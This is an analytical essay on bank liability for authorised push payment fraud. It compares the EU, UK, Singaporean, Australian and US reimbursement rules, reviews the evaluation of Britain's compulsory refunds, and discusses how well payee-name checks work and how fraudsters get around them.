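The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is close to becoming law. The Council voted unanimously in October to adopt it (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in late 2028. Payee-name checks will extend to all credit transfers six months later.

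For now, customers bear most of the losses. In Ireland, payment users bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in fraud losses that resident providers recorded in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) published in April gives customers three ways to avoid the loss from an authorised payment. The best known is Article 59, which requires a consumer's PSP to refund the payment in full if a fraudster posed as that PSP using communication channels associated with it, such as its telephone number. The consumer must notify the PSP without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The PSP then has 15 business days to pay or explain why it won't, and it can refuse only if it proves fraud or gross negligence by the consumer.

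This covers far fewer frauds than the British rule. Parliament's earlier draft, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024), would also have covered impersonation of any other relevant public or private body. The final version would not help someone in the Philipps' position, whose caller claimed to come from a regulator, or the victim of a false invoice or a romance scam. However, it has no cap, so a consumer who lost €700,000 to a fake bank employee could get all of it back.

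Under Article 57, the payer's PSP must refund a payment that went wrong because somebody failed to check the payee's name properly. If the payee's PSP was at fault, it must compensate the payer's PSP. The article doesn't cover a payer who saw a correct warning about the name and paid anyway.

Article 65 has received less attention but may matter more. If the payer's PSP has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, it must suspend the payment. If it fails to do so, the payer bears none of the loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. This is close to the duty that Mrs Philipp asked the English courts to recognise. Article 65 protects any payer, including a business, and isn't limited to particular types of scam. The PSP must prove that it complied.

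How much difference this makes will depend on what counts as an objectively justified reason. An unusual payment does not automatically qualify, and a failed name check isn't enough by itself. For an instant transfer, the PSP has about ten seconds to decide and need not contact the customer first. A PSP may argue that the system left it no real chance to detect the fraud, and the courts will then have to decide how good the PSP's monitoring should have been.

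The regulation also changes the rules on unauthorised payments. Article 55 makes the PSP prove that a customer authorised a disputed payment, and successful strong authentication is not necessarily sufficient proof. This should help the owner in case B, whose own signature counts against them. But a PSP that has good reason to suspect gross negligence will be able to investigate for up to 15 business days before refunding, which removes much of what the Polish customer won in October.

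One recital, a passage that explains the law's purpose, says that fraudsters are "blurring" the difference between authorised and unauthorised payments and that courts should consider the conditions under which a customer consented. An EU court might use it to treat some payments by manipulated customers as unauthorised, which *Philipp* rules out in England. The articles are narrower. They define a payment as unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent, and leave deceived customers who made the payment themselves to the special refund rules.

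### Singapore, Australia and the United States

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024 and covers phishing, in which a fraudster uses credentials that the victim entered on a fake website. It gives banks and telecoms firms specific duties. Banks must, for example, send alerts about outgoing payments and impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after someone activates a new security token. Telecoms firms must filter text messages for known scam links.

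The framework then allocates the loss in order. If the bank broke one of its duties, it pays. If it complied but the telecoms firm did not, the telecoms firm pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. Such a customer would usually be better off in Britain or the EU, where a payment made with stolen credentials counts as unauthorised and is normally refunded. The framework does not cover victims who made the payment themselves, for example in an investment or romance scam.

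Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament enacted in February 2025, covers a much wider range of scams but does not promise a refund. Firms in sectors that the government designates, starting with banks, telecoms and certain digital platforms, must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. To get compensation under the framework, a victim must show that a firm failed in these duties, and several firms may have to share the loss. Regulators can also seek fines of more than A$50 million.

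In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, which it defines as those "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority". This includes transfers made by a thief who tricked the consumer into revealing a password, but not transfers the consumer was tricked into making. For unauthorised transfers, a consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days is liable for at most $50, even if they were careless.

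| Regime | What triggers a refund | Who pays | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement requirement | A fraudster deceived an eligible customer into making a UK transfer | Sending and receiving PSPs, half each | Payments abroad or in cryptocurrency; larger businesses; gross negligence; losses above £85,000 |
| EU, Article 59 | A fraudster posed as the consumer's own PSP | The consumer's PSP | Other impersonation; purchase, investment and romance scams; businesses; gross negligence |
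| EU, Article 57 | A PSP failed to provide a correct name check | The payer's PSP, which can recover from another firm at fault | Frauds in which the check worked |
| EU, Article 65 | The PSP had good reason to suspect fraud but did not suspend the payment | The payer's PSP | Frauds that the PSP had no good reason to suspect |
| Singapore | A bank or telecoms firm failed in a listed duty and phishing caused a loss | The bank first, otherwise the telecoms firm | Payments that victims made themselves; cases in which both firms complied |
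| Australia | A designated firm's failure contributed to a scam loss | The firm or firms at fault | Losses without a breach |
| US Regulation E | Someone else made a transfer without the consumer's authority | The consumer's bank, apart from the consumer's limited share | Payments that consumers made themselves; wire transfers; business accounts |

These regimes differ in their grounds for reimbursement as well as their generosity. Under the British requirement and Article 59, reimbursement depends on what happened to the customer, so a victim can qualify even if every firm met its obligations. Singapore and Australia base it on what the firms did wrong, which gives firms a clearer way to avoid liability but leaves some victims with the whole loss through no fault of their own.

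### Why make a bank pay for someone else's lie?

The usual argument for making the bank liable, even though it didn't deceive the customer, is that it is better placed to prevent the fraud. The customer in case C sees one email and one account number, while the fraudster's bank can see whose name is on the account, when they opened it, who else has paid into it and how quickly the money leaves.

The Payment Systems Regulator uses this argument to justify charging the receiving PSP as well. That firm provides the account the fraudster controls, but it has no contract with the victim, and under the traditional rule it had little financial reason to look for victims who were customers of other firms. A bank that can detect fraud but does not pay for the losses will tend to underinvest in preventing it.

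The 50:50 split weakens this incentive, however. Suppose a better check on new accounts would cost a receiving bank £3 million a year and prevent £5 million of reimbursable fraud. The bank bears only half of those losses, so it would save £2.5 million and end up £500,000 worse off. If the receiving bank bore all the losses, it would buy the check, but the sending bank would then have no financial reason to stop suspicious payments. An even split is a reasonable compromise when both banks can help prevent fraud, though it leaves some worthwhile checks unfunded.

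Another, simpler argument for refunds is that they act as insurance. A bank can spread a £50,000 loss over millions of customers, whereas the same loss can ruin one person's retirement. This justifies refunds even when no one could have prevented the fraud, but it also means that other customers may pay for them through higher charges or lower interest.

### Moral hazard, cost and the firms that carried the lie

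People may take less care if they know someone else will cover their losses, which economists call moral hazard. Both the British regulator and the EU text give it as a reason to limit refunds, and it is the official reason for the £100 excess.

The objection is stronger for some scams than for others. A person who thinks they are saving their money from thieves isn't weighing the chance of a refund, because they don't think they are taking a risk. Someone tempted by a suspiciously cheap games console might well consider it. The excess happens to fit this difference fairly well, since it is about 15% of the average loss in a purchase scam but less than 1% in an investment scam, where it can hardly affect anyone's decision. Whether customers became less careful after October 2024 is an empirical question for the evaluation of the policy.

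A second moral hazard is that a customer may invent a fraud and split the refund with an accomplice. The sending PSP can refuse the claim if it detects that the fraud was invented. It alone makes that decision, although the receiving PSP can submit evidence and pays half of any refund.

The EU text also argues that refunding every fraudulent payment would be disproportionate and very costly. Banks that have to pay for fraud will also delay or refuse more payments, including some honest ones. They may also close accounts that look risky, which harms innocent customers. The older rule of strict obedience at least protected customers from losses such as a house purchase falling through because of a mistaken block.

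Banks most often object that others should share the cost of refunds. Many frauds begin with an advertisement on a social network or a text message under a false name, but online platforms and telecoms firms contribute nothing to refunds under the British rules. A bank may see a strange payment without knowing about the advertisement, while the platform has the advertisement, and perhaps complaints about it, but never sees the payment. Making only the bank liable gives the platform no reason to act on what it knows.

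Making platforms pay raises the problem of establishing how much each firm contributed to a particular loss. Singapore avoids this by using a fixed order to decide which one firm pays the whole amount, but that order does not include platforms. Australia includes them, but disputes over who failed to do what could be slow. Britain's rule is quicker for victims because their own PSP pays them first and settles with the other PSP afterwards.

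The European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a press release on the political agreement of November 2025, announced that platforms would have to compensate PSPs for refunds if they knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The articles on platforms in the April 2026 text require the largest platforms to set up channels for communicating with PSPs, warn their users about scams, and check that advertisers of financial services have authorisation. These articles do not themselves give PSPs a right to compensation, so a bank seeking repayment from a platform would need some other legal basis.

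## Policy evaluation: what happened when UK banks had to reimburse victims

Having to refund victims gives banks a financial reason to prevent fraud. On 1 July 2026, Frontier Economics published its evaluation of whether this worked in Britain. In the first year of the reimbursement requirement, losses to scams over Faster Payments were about 21% lower than in 2023, and victims got back more of what they lost. There is fairly good evidence that the rule helped cause the fall in scams that victims notice quickly, but hardly any evidence yet on scams that take a year or more to be discovered.

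### An evaluation without a control group

Frontier Economics could not use the best test, which would compare firms that had to pay refunds with similar firms that did not, because the rule applied to every firm from the same day. It also judged other countries too different to serve as a benchmark, so it used contribution analysis. The evaluators first set out how the policy was supposed to work: liability changes firms' incentives, firms tighten their controls, and fraud falls. They then looked for evidence of each step and considered other explanations for the result. This method can make a causal claim more or less believable, but it can't measure how much of the fall the policy caused.

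The regulator used its legal powers to obtain monthly data for April 2023 to September 2025 from 23 PSPs, which handle about 95% of Faster Payments. The evaluators also conducted 25 interviews, 11 of them with PSPs, and received 15 replies to a voluntary survey.

The evaluators mainly compared April to December 2023 with the 12 months from October 2024. They treated the months in between as a transition because the regulator had settled the rules in December 2023 and firms may have started preparing immediately.

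The evaluators dated each scam by when the victim paid. Victims of recent scams have had less time to realise what happened, so to make the two periods comparable, the evaluators counted only losses that victims reported within six months of paying. That rule captures 80% of the losses reported for 2023. The other 20% includes many investment and romance scams.

### Lower losses and higher refunds

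The 21% fall amounts to £73 million a year after adjusting for the yearly summer peak in scams. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. The number of scam payments dropped from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of small purchase and advance fee scams. Open Banking describes a similar pattern in its own data for early 2026, with more frequent cases and an average loss of £676.

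Firms had very different starting points. Relative to the payments they handled, the worst affected received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the least affected. The firms with the most fraud then improved the most:

| Scam money as a share of payments | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Received by the firm's customers | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by 23% at most, and not at all at some firms |
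| Sent by the firm's customers | Fell by 43% to 88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

Refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%. Firms that had followed the voluntary code before October 2024 refunded between 48% and 94% of losses, and the others between 21% and 45%. Some of this gap comes from differences in record-keeping, and some from losses the rule does not cover.

The rest comes from how firms apply the rule. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never refused a claim for that reason. The share of claimants judged vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38% across firms, which is hard to explain by differences between their customers alone. Firms that had not joined the code charged the optional excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for members. The Payment Systems Regulator has promised to consult on more consistent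 treatment before the end of 2026.

### What the firms changed

The most common change was closer monitoring of outgoing payments, which 20 of the 23 firms reported. One bank told Frontier Economics that it runs 33 AI models on its payments and combines their results to decide which payments staff should discuss with the customer. Some firms bought data on the risk of the receiving account, or on how the customer was using their phone or computer, which can suggest that the customer is being manipulated.

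Firms became more willing to interrupt suspicious payments. Eight introduced holds or pauses while they investigated. About 12 increased their direct contact with customers, and some set up specialist teams to talk people through a payment and help them see it differently, which the firms call "breaking the spell". This takes a lot of staff time, so they keep it for payments that already look risky.

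Firms also looked harder at the accounts that receive the money. They tightened checks on new customers, watched incoming payments for signs of a mule account, and froze suspicious funds before the holder could pass them on. A few traced the money to a second mule. Several used information from scam-baiting, in which people pose as victims to learn which accounts fraudsters use.

These measures work without strengthening authentication because they use information that the payer's fingerprint and one-time code do not contain, such as the receiving account's history or what the customer says when bank staff call.

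This information is still scattered across firms. One small PSP complained that when it blocks a suspected fraudster, the same person turns up with an account at another firm. Firms say data sharing is worth paying for only once most other firms have joined, and attempts to make it compulsory have stalled.

Stopping the payment is especially important because firms rarely get the money back afterwards. Sending PSPs recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims and at least some money in 28% of claims. The large banks that had followed the code recovered the most, at 19% by value, while small firms recovered 5% or 6%. Most of the money that victims receive therefore comes from the banks, and the fraudsters keep most of what they stole. No comparable figures exist from before October 2024, so it is unclear whether recovery has improved.

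### What it cost, and where some of the fraud went

The evaluation's estimate of the net benefit is the fall in losses minus the extra cost to firms, which was between £44 million and £56 million a year:

- With the higher cost, £73m − £56m = £17m.
- With the lower cost, £73m − £44m = £29m.

Fraud prevention accounts for £31 million to £42 million of the cost, and the rest covers claims handling, disputes and reporting. These figures are rough because Frontier Economics scaled them up from the estimates of 17 firms, which found it hard to separate spending caused by the policy from what they would have spent anyway.

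The sum excludes refunds because they move money from firms to victims without changing the total. Firms overall did not pay more in refunds than before. At the old refund rate of 54%, a £73 million fall in fraud saved them about £39 million, and raising the rate to 65% on the remaining losses cost them about £39 million more. But three firms faced a noticeable increase in refund costs, which came to 2.6% of revenue at one of them.

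The calculation attributes the whole £73 million fall to the policy. To cover its costs, the policy must have caused at least 60% of the fall if the lower cost estimate is right, or 77% if the higher one is.

A second estimate also accounts for scams that take longer to report and fraud that may have moved abroad. If the slower-reported scams fell by the same proportion as the others, the full reduction is £73 million divided by 0.8, or about £91 million. Losses on international payments from personal accounts, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If this £39 million increase was all fraud that the policy pushed abroad, the net benefit is between −£4 million and £8 million, or roughly break-even. The evaluators still think the true figure is probably positive, because they expect fraud would have grown without the policy.

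The policy probably did not cause the whole increase in international fraud, because much of the increase came in 2024. But firms were already tightening their controls that year, so some fraudsters may have moved early. Most people the evaluators interviewed also believed that fraud was shifting to other kinds of payment.

Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew even more, from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. They had been rising steadily since the spring of 2023, which suggests that cryptocurrency scams were spreading regardless of the reimbursement requirement. The data behind the 21% fall already include most of these payments, so there is no need to subtract them again.

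### Did customers become careless?

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), in its online dashboard of refund data, finds no sign that people stopped checking whom they were paying because they could count on a refund, although some critics had expected them to. Firms rejected 3% of claims between October 2024 and March 2026 because the customer had not taken enough care, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026.

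However, rejections are a poor measure of carelessness because they include only the cases in which a firm could prove gross negligence. Firms told Frontier Economics that this exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. There is also no comparable earlier figure.

Low awareness of the refunds is a better reason to doubt that they made people careless. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and only about half of victims tried to get their money back. People who don't know about refunds can't shop less carefully because of them. The first year was therefore a weak test, and the result could change as more people learn about the rule.

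FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports on a survey by the regulator in which reimbursed victims said they felt more vigilant afterwards. People who have just been defrauded would be expected to feel that way with or without a refund, and their answers reveal little about everyone else. The rise in small purchase scams in 2025 is the only trend that fits the critics' prediction, but it could equally be explained by fraudsters choosing small payments because banks are less likely to stop them.

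False claims also seem rare. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they had confirmed that the claimant had invented the fraud. A few firms suspected that such claims were increasing but could not prove it.

### Why UK Finance shows a rise

FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025. This seems to contradict the evaluation, mainly because the two sources date frauds differently.

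Suppose someone pays £20,000 into a fake investment in March 2024, discovers the fraud in September 2025, and has their claim settled in October 2025. UK Finance counts the loss in 2025, when the bank closed the claim. The evaluation dates it to March 2024, seven months before the rule began, but leaves it out of the comparison because the victim took more than six months to report it.

Investment scams fit this explanation well. Losses from them rose by 40% in 2025, accounting for about two thirds of the increase in APP losses. Victims may take an average of 18 months to report these scams, based on 594 cases from Refundee, a company that represents people whose claims may be unusually difficult. When the evaluators regrouped their own data by claim date and excluded investment scams, the levels and trends broadly matched UK Finance's.

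Replying to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) agreed that the dates explain the discrepancy but pointed out that dating by transaction under-reports slow frauds. It also argued that refunds are "not stopping fraud". UK Finance's total better shows how much fraud banks are dealing with now, while the evaluation better shows whether criminals succeeded less often after October 2024, at least in frauds that come to light within six months.

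### What share of losses do victims get back?

The published answers include 61%, 65%, 88% and 97%. They differ because each one divides by something else.

In 2025 banks returned £354.3 million to victims, or 61% of all APP losses, according to UK Finance (2026). Those losses include those of businesses and those on payments abroad, most of which the rule does not cover.

| Rate | Share of what? | Source |
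|---|---|---|
| 61% | All money lost to APP fraud in cases closed in 2025 | UK Finance |
| 65% | All confirmed losses by consumers over Faster Payments, including many that the rule does not cover | Frontier Economics |
| 88% | The value of claims that firms judged reimbursable, from October 2024 to March 2026 | Payment Systems Regulator |
| 97% | Claims within the scope of the policy | Payment Systems Regulator |

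The refund rate depends on which payments are included and whether it measures money or victims. In a hypothetical example, three victims lose £1,000 each. The first pays a fraudster's British account and gets back £900 after the £100 excess. The second sends money to a cryptocurrency exchange, the third sends it abroad, and neither gets anything back. On UK Finance's basis, which includes all three payments, the refund rate is £900 out of £3,000, or 30%. The evaluation leaves out the international payment, which raises the rate to 45%. The regulator's dashboard also leaves out the cryptocurrency payment, which raises it to 90%. The share of eligible victims who received a refund is 100%.

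The regulator may have calculated the 97% figure using that last method, but its statement doesn't include a formula. The figure also matches the share of claims left after subtracting the 3% that firms reject for lack of care.

The 88% refund rate is an imperfect measure of how well firms treat victims because it excludes losses from rejected claims. A firm that wrongly rejects many claims can therefore still have a high rate. Customers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, and firms found 301,500 of them reimbursable. Many of the others were presumably civil disputes or otherwise outside the rules, but the refund rate doesn't measure how many of the rejections were correct.

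Some of these percentages also appear elsewhere with different meanings. On its dashboard, the regulator compares its 88% with another 61%, which is UK Finance's rate for personal accounts in 2024. There is also a second 65% in the latest half-yearly figures. Business Quarter reports that banks returned £205.7 million in the first half of 2026, or 65% of all APP losses, up from 62% a year earlier (UK Finance, 2025). The share refunded is therefore still rising slowly on the widest measure, but it has barely moved on the regulator's narrower one, reaching 89% in the first quarter of 2026.

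The lower figures are a better guide for someone who has just been defrauded and doesn't know whether the rule covers them. The rise from 54% to 65% is the most useful result because it compares figures measured on the same basis, which is the only way to tell whether the policy improved matters. The Payment Systems Regulator warns against comparing its figures with those from before the policy, because the definition of an APP scam changed.

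### Did compulsory refunds cause the fall?

The main evidence that liability caused the improvements is which firms improved most. Receiving firms had paid almost nothing towards refunds before October 2024 and then became liable for half. The firms that received the most scam money improved the most, as we would expect if liability matters. Firms outside the voluntary code faced the biggest change as senders, and they were more likely than the others to describe new systems rather than refinements to old ones.

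The firms' stated motives support this. One firm outside the code expected refunds to cost it £15 million to £20 million a year, and its chief executive led a review of its controls. It told Frontier Economics that reducing this exposure was, "to be brutally honest", the main reason for the investment. A firm that wanted to look good would have said it was protecting its customers, as many others did. A large bank inside the code said it had already planned its work on outgoing payments, but that the 50:50 split strengthened the case for looking for mules. In October 2023, the regulator had begun publishing tables of each large banking group's fraud and refund rates. Firms used these to compare themselves with others, but few said they had changed what they did as a result.

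The pattern across firms is weaker evidence than it looks, because of regression to the mean. Suppose a criminal gang targets one small bank in 2023. The bank's fraud rate that year is unusually high, and it will probably fall the next year whatever the bank does. Luck of this kind helped determine which firms were among the five worst and five best in 2023, so part of the contrast between the two groups would have appeared without any policy. But regression to the mean can't explain why the total for all firms fell, and it is unlikely to account for falls as large as 94%.

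Other anti-fraud efforts coincided with the refund rule. More firms introduced payee-name checks in October 2023 and October 2024, although the largest banks had done so years earlier. The law allowing PSPs to hold suspicious payments for longer took effect three weeks after the refund rule, and the FCA was pressing firms to deal with mule accounts. A firm that tightened its controls in late 2024 may have been responding to all of these.

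Fraud may also have been falling already. UK Finance's total for APP losses fell in both 2022 and 2023, and the evaluators' calculation adjusts for the summer peak but not for a longer trend. They think fraud would otherwise have risen, because people make more payments online and AI helps criminals deceive them, which is plausible but can't be observed. The fall is far too large to be ordinary monthly variation (p < 0.00001), but the test doesn't show what caused it.

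Compulsory refunds probably caused a good part of the fall in scams that surface quickly, and the evidence is strongest for the checks on receiving accounts. The regulator made a stronger claim, announcing nearly 35,000 fewer scams a year "due to the policy". The evaluation calls the refund rule a key driver of the fall in losses but says it can't be definitive about the size of the effect.

The figures published since July 2026 are less encouraging. APP losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier, and cases rose by 25%. Slow reporting is becoming a less convincing explanation, because if investment scams take about 18 months to surface, many of the claims that banks closed in spring 2026 concern payments made around the time the rule began, or later. Losses to advance fee fraud, one of the small scams already increasing in the evaluators' data, grew by 73% to £34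 million, and cases more than doubled. These totals include payments outside the rule, so they don't show that the policy has stopped working.

The regulator's dashboard covers only payments within the rule. Refunds reached a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, yet the number of reimbursable claims was 6% lower than in the third quarter of 2025. Some growth in value was inevitable because the dashboard excludes payments made before 7 October 2024. At first it could include only frauds that victims had noticed quickly, and slower, larger frauds have entered the data since.

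A fair test of the policy's effect on investment scams would give victims in both periods the same time to report them. If that time is two years, the last payments in the evaluation's first year, made in September 2025, cannot be compared fairly until September 2027. Even then, the 13-month limit on claims could distort the result, because victims who discover a fraud after the limit have less reason to report it, and unreported losses make the policy look more successful than it was.

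## Trials and field data: payee-name checks and scam warnings

Compulsory refunds give banks a reason to prevent fraud, but banks still need a way to dissuade a customer who is determined to pay. The most common is the payee-name check, which tells payers whether the name they entered matches the name on the account. Banks also show warnings, ask what a payment is for, delay it, or call the customer.

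### How the check works

Banks route a transfer by its account number. Without a name check, a payer can type "Harris Building Ltd" next to a fraudster's account number, and the money will go to the fraudster. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), a customer guide from the Spanish central bank, explains the extra step in the EU version. The British one works in much the same way:

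1. The payer enters the payee's name and account number.
2. The payer's bank sends them to the bank that holds the account.
3. That bank compares the name with its own records and sends back one of four answers.
4. The payer sees the answer and decides whether to go ahead.

| Answer | Example | What the payer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The payer types "Harris Building Ltd", and so do the bank's records | The names agree |
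| Close match | The payer types "Haris Building" | The name on the account, so the payer can correct their own version |
| No match | The account belongs to someone else, or to the builder under a very different name | The names differ |
| Unable to check | The other bank does not answer, or does not offer the check | Nothing about the name |

Under the EU rules, unless the payee-name check returns a full match, the bank must warn the payer that the money may reach someone they did not intend to pay, according to *Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)*, a guide from Betaalvereniging, the Dutch payments association. Each bank chooses its own wording.

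The payer can usually continue after a name mismatch, so the check alone rarely stops a payment. It shows the payer a fact that the fraudster's email cannot change, but the payer has to act on it. The check is therefore partly a behavioural intervention, and its success depends on how the payer interprets two or three lines of text.

In the UK, the check runs when a customer adds a payee or changes a saved payee's account details. Customers who go ahead despite a mismatch therefore see no name warning on later payments to the same account, and those who saved a fraudster as a payee before their bank introduced the check may never have seen one.

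Names can also be hard to match. In *Verification of Payee*, Cazenave and Hollette, two managers at the French bank Natixis, describe payers who copy a name from an official bank document and still don't get a full match, because the document and the bank's records use different versions of the name. The Euro Banking Association, an industry body, lists other causes in its own *Verification of Payee*, such as aliases, shortened names and firms that collect payments on behalf of others. If the builder's invoices say "Harris Kitchens" and the account is in the name of "J. Harris Holdings Ltd", an honest payment may produce a warning.

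### From the Netherlands to the rest of Europe

All the large Dutch banks have offered a name check since 2017, according to the IT magazine Computable. In the UK, the Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups, which handled about 90% of Faster Payments and CHAPS transactions, to introduce one in 2020. In 2022 it extended the duty to about 400 more firms, with deadlines in October 2023 and October 2024. Over 320 organisations now offer the check and run more than 2 million checks a day, according to the regulator's *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025).

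Payment service providers in the euro area have had to offer free payee-name checks since 9 October 2025. The industry scheme that connects them had 2,782 members within a month, of which 2,713 were ready to operate, according to the European Payments Council's *Status Update on SCT Inst Scheme, QR-Code Standardisation and VOP Scheme* (2025). The council, which runs the scheme, thought the launch had gone better than expected apart from some "teething problems".

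Australia is introducing its own version. The Payment Systems Regulator's press release *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* attributes this to the success of the British service. It quotes the regulator's managing director calling the service "a significant success story in preventing fraud", but the regulator's data support a more modest claim.

### Fewer payments to the wrong account

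The check has worked best against honest mistakes. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) reports that the value of payments customers of the six British banking groups accidentally sent to the wrong account fell by 35% in the first full year of checks. The figure covers only mistakes a name check could catch, such as a mistyped digit or wrong details from the payee, which made up only about a quarter of all misdirected payments.

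The timing suggests that the check caused the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator's call for views, *Confirmation of Payee* (May 2021), found that these mistakes began to fall as a share of payments in early 2020, when the first banks switched on the check. They fell further as other banks joined, then levelled off. Some mistakes continued because banks could not run the check in 10% to 15% of cases, and others because customers saw a mismatch and paid anyway.

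A customer who has mistyped a digit has good reason to welcome a payee-name warning, and nobody is on the phone telling them to ignore it.

### What happened to fraud

For fraud, the best British evidence compares firms with the check and firms without it. The Payment Systems Regulator looked at scams that the six groups' customers had fallen for, counting only malicious redirection. It then estimated how much the rate of these scams had fallen at receiving firms with the check, relative to those without it, since the third quarter of 2020:

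| Period ending | Change in value | Change in number |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

The number of scams fell more than their value, so the check seems to have stopped mainly the smaller ones.

If the check makes fraudsters move to firms without it, comparing the two groups of firms exaggerates its effect. Suppose each group would otherwise receive 100 scams, and the check makes fraudsters move 10 of them to firms without it. Firms with the check then receive 90 scams and the others receive 110. The first group's count is now 18% lower than the second's, but the total is still 200.

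In late 2020, scams fell at receiving firms that had payee-name checks and rose at those that didn't. Firms without the checks handled less than 5% of the value of Faster Payments, but by 2022 they were receiving 15% to 20% of the value of these scams.

The starting date could bias the result the other way. By the third quarter of 2020, most of the six groups' customers already had the check, so the comparison leaves out any fraud it prevented when it was first introduced.

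The last row of the table is the most worrying because the effect disappears. Four payment firms told the Payment Systems Regulator that the benefits were probably shrinking because fraudsters had learned to prepare victims for the check. That would explain the result, but so would a change in which firms remained without the check, or one unusual quarter. The question can't be settled by comparing firms in later data, because nearly every firm now has the check, leaving no comparison group. Losses to malicious redirection have since fallen, as they should if the check works, but other controls improved over the same years.

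The regulator was enthusiastic about extending the check to the remaining firms, but the expected benefits did not clearly exceed the costs. Applying the 10% to 17% reduction to the value of fraudulent payments those firms sent and received, it estimated savings of £6.5 million to £19 million a year. It expected fewer accidental payments to save another £2 million. Its best estimate of the cost was £20 million a year, within a range of £12 million to £40 million.

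The regulator went ahead because it thought the figures understated the benefit. The figures left out victims' distress and the value of closing the gap fraudsters were using. I think this was reasonable, since fraudsters can move a scam to an unprotected firm only while such firms exist. But the decision rested on a judgement about full coverage that nobody had tested in Britain.

A company that supplies name checks told the regulator that near-universal coverage in another European country had cut both fraud and misdirected payments by over three quarters. The regulator warned that this figure, which is the company's own, might overstate what Britain could expect. Name checks also do not keep total fraud down for good. *Banks and payment institutions take action against payment fraud* (2026), from the Dutch central bank (DNB), reports that payment fraud in the Netherlands is "on the rise"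 nine years after the large banks introduced name checks.

Commenting on the EU's proposal, the German banks' joint committee, GBIC (2023), wrote that compulsory name matching "will do little to prevent fraud" and could be abused. Banks had an interest in avoiding the cost, and the British results suggest they were too pessimistic about redirection, at least for the first year or two. But they were right about frauds in which the payee is the person the victim meant to pay.

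### What people do after a mismatch

In its 2021 data, the Payment Systems Regulator found "a significant number" of scams in which the victim had seen a mismatch and paid anyway. Fraud records can't show how often people ignore the check, because they leave out those who saw a mismatch and stopped. If 100 people see a mismatch while paying a fraudster and 90 of them stop, the records contain only the 10 who carried on.

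To work out the true rate, a bank would need to know about the people who stopped, but they rarely report the attempt, and many payers give up for unrelated reasons. The best British clue comes from the Lending Standards Board, which oversaw the voluntary refund code. It found that name-check warnings accounted for a quarter of abandoned transactions at four firms, though some of those transactions were presumably legitimate.

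The Payment Systems Regulator's October 2021 response paper, *Confirmation of Payee*, reports that the number and value of scams that went ahead after a "no match" warning had continued to fall. More people may have been heeding the warning, but fraudsters may also have been steering victims towards accounts that would match or that nobody could check.

French data show how rarely a mismatch puts people off. Natixis reported these results for December 2025 and January 2026, across all the transactions it checked:

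| Answer | Share of checks |
|---|---|
| Match | 66% |
| Close match | 13% |
| No match | 19% |
| No answer | 2% |

Cazenave and Hollette also saw little change in the total number of transfers. If payers had abandoned half of the 19% of payments that got "no match", transfers would have fallen by almost a tenth. Most of these payers must therefore have paid in the end, whether or not they corrected the name. This was probably the right decision for nearly all of them, because far fewer than 19% of payments are fraudulent.

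An inconclusive check can also deter people from making genuine payments. Suppliers told the Payment Systems Regulator about savers who had opened accounts with building societies and pension funds that did not yet offer the check. The savers' banks warned that they could not verify the new accounts, so some savers never transferred the money.

Several organisations told the regulator in 2021 that some customers didn't understand the check's results and confused "no match", "partial match" and "not available". Others blamed "click fatigue", the tendency to press "continue" after too many screens. Some wanted every bank to use the same wording, while the banks that already had the check were broadly happy with minimum standards.

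### Frauds that pass the check

A payee-name match proves only that the name the payer typed is the name on the account. The account may still belong to someone other than the person the payer has in mind, and fraudsters exploit this in several ways.

The simplest is to be the payee, like the dishonest builder in case D, whose name matches.

A fraudster can also choose the name that the victim types. If the money is going to a mule called Sarah Cole, the caller says that Sarah Cole is the bank's security manager, and the check reports a match. British banks told the Payment Systems Regulator that fraudsters use such matches to convince victims that a payment is genuine. In this situation the victim is worse off than with no check.

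Companies are vulnerable to a variation on this. A fraudster alters an invoice, tells the customer that name checks work better for individuals, and asks for the transfer to be made out to the supplier's chief financial officer. Chrystel-Anne Pomel, Natixis's anti-fraud coordinator, described this trick within months of the EU launch. The customer has an innocent explanation for paying a personal account, and if the fraudster gives the mule's name as the officer's, the check will show a match.

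A more ambitious fraudster can register a company under the supplier's name and open an account for it, as Rimasauskas did in Latvia to defraud Google and Facebook. Cazenave and Hollette recommend comparing official identifiers, such as VAT numbers, because they leave less room for interpretation. This check would have revealed a mismatch with the Latvian company if a clerk had taken the VAT number from last year's records, but not if the clerk had copied it from the fraudulent invoice.

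A fraudster who expects the names not to match can explain the mismatch in advance. In a "safe account" scam, the caller says the account is too new for the system to recognise, so the mismatch seems to confirm the story when it appears.

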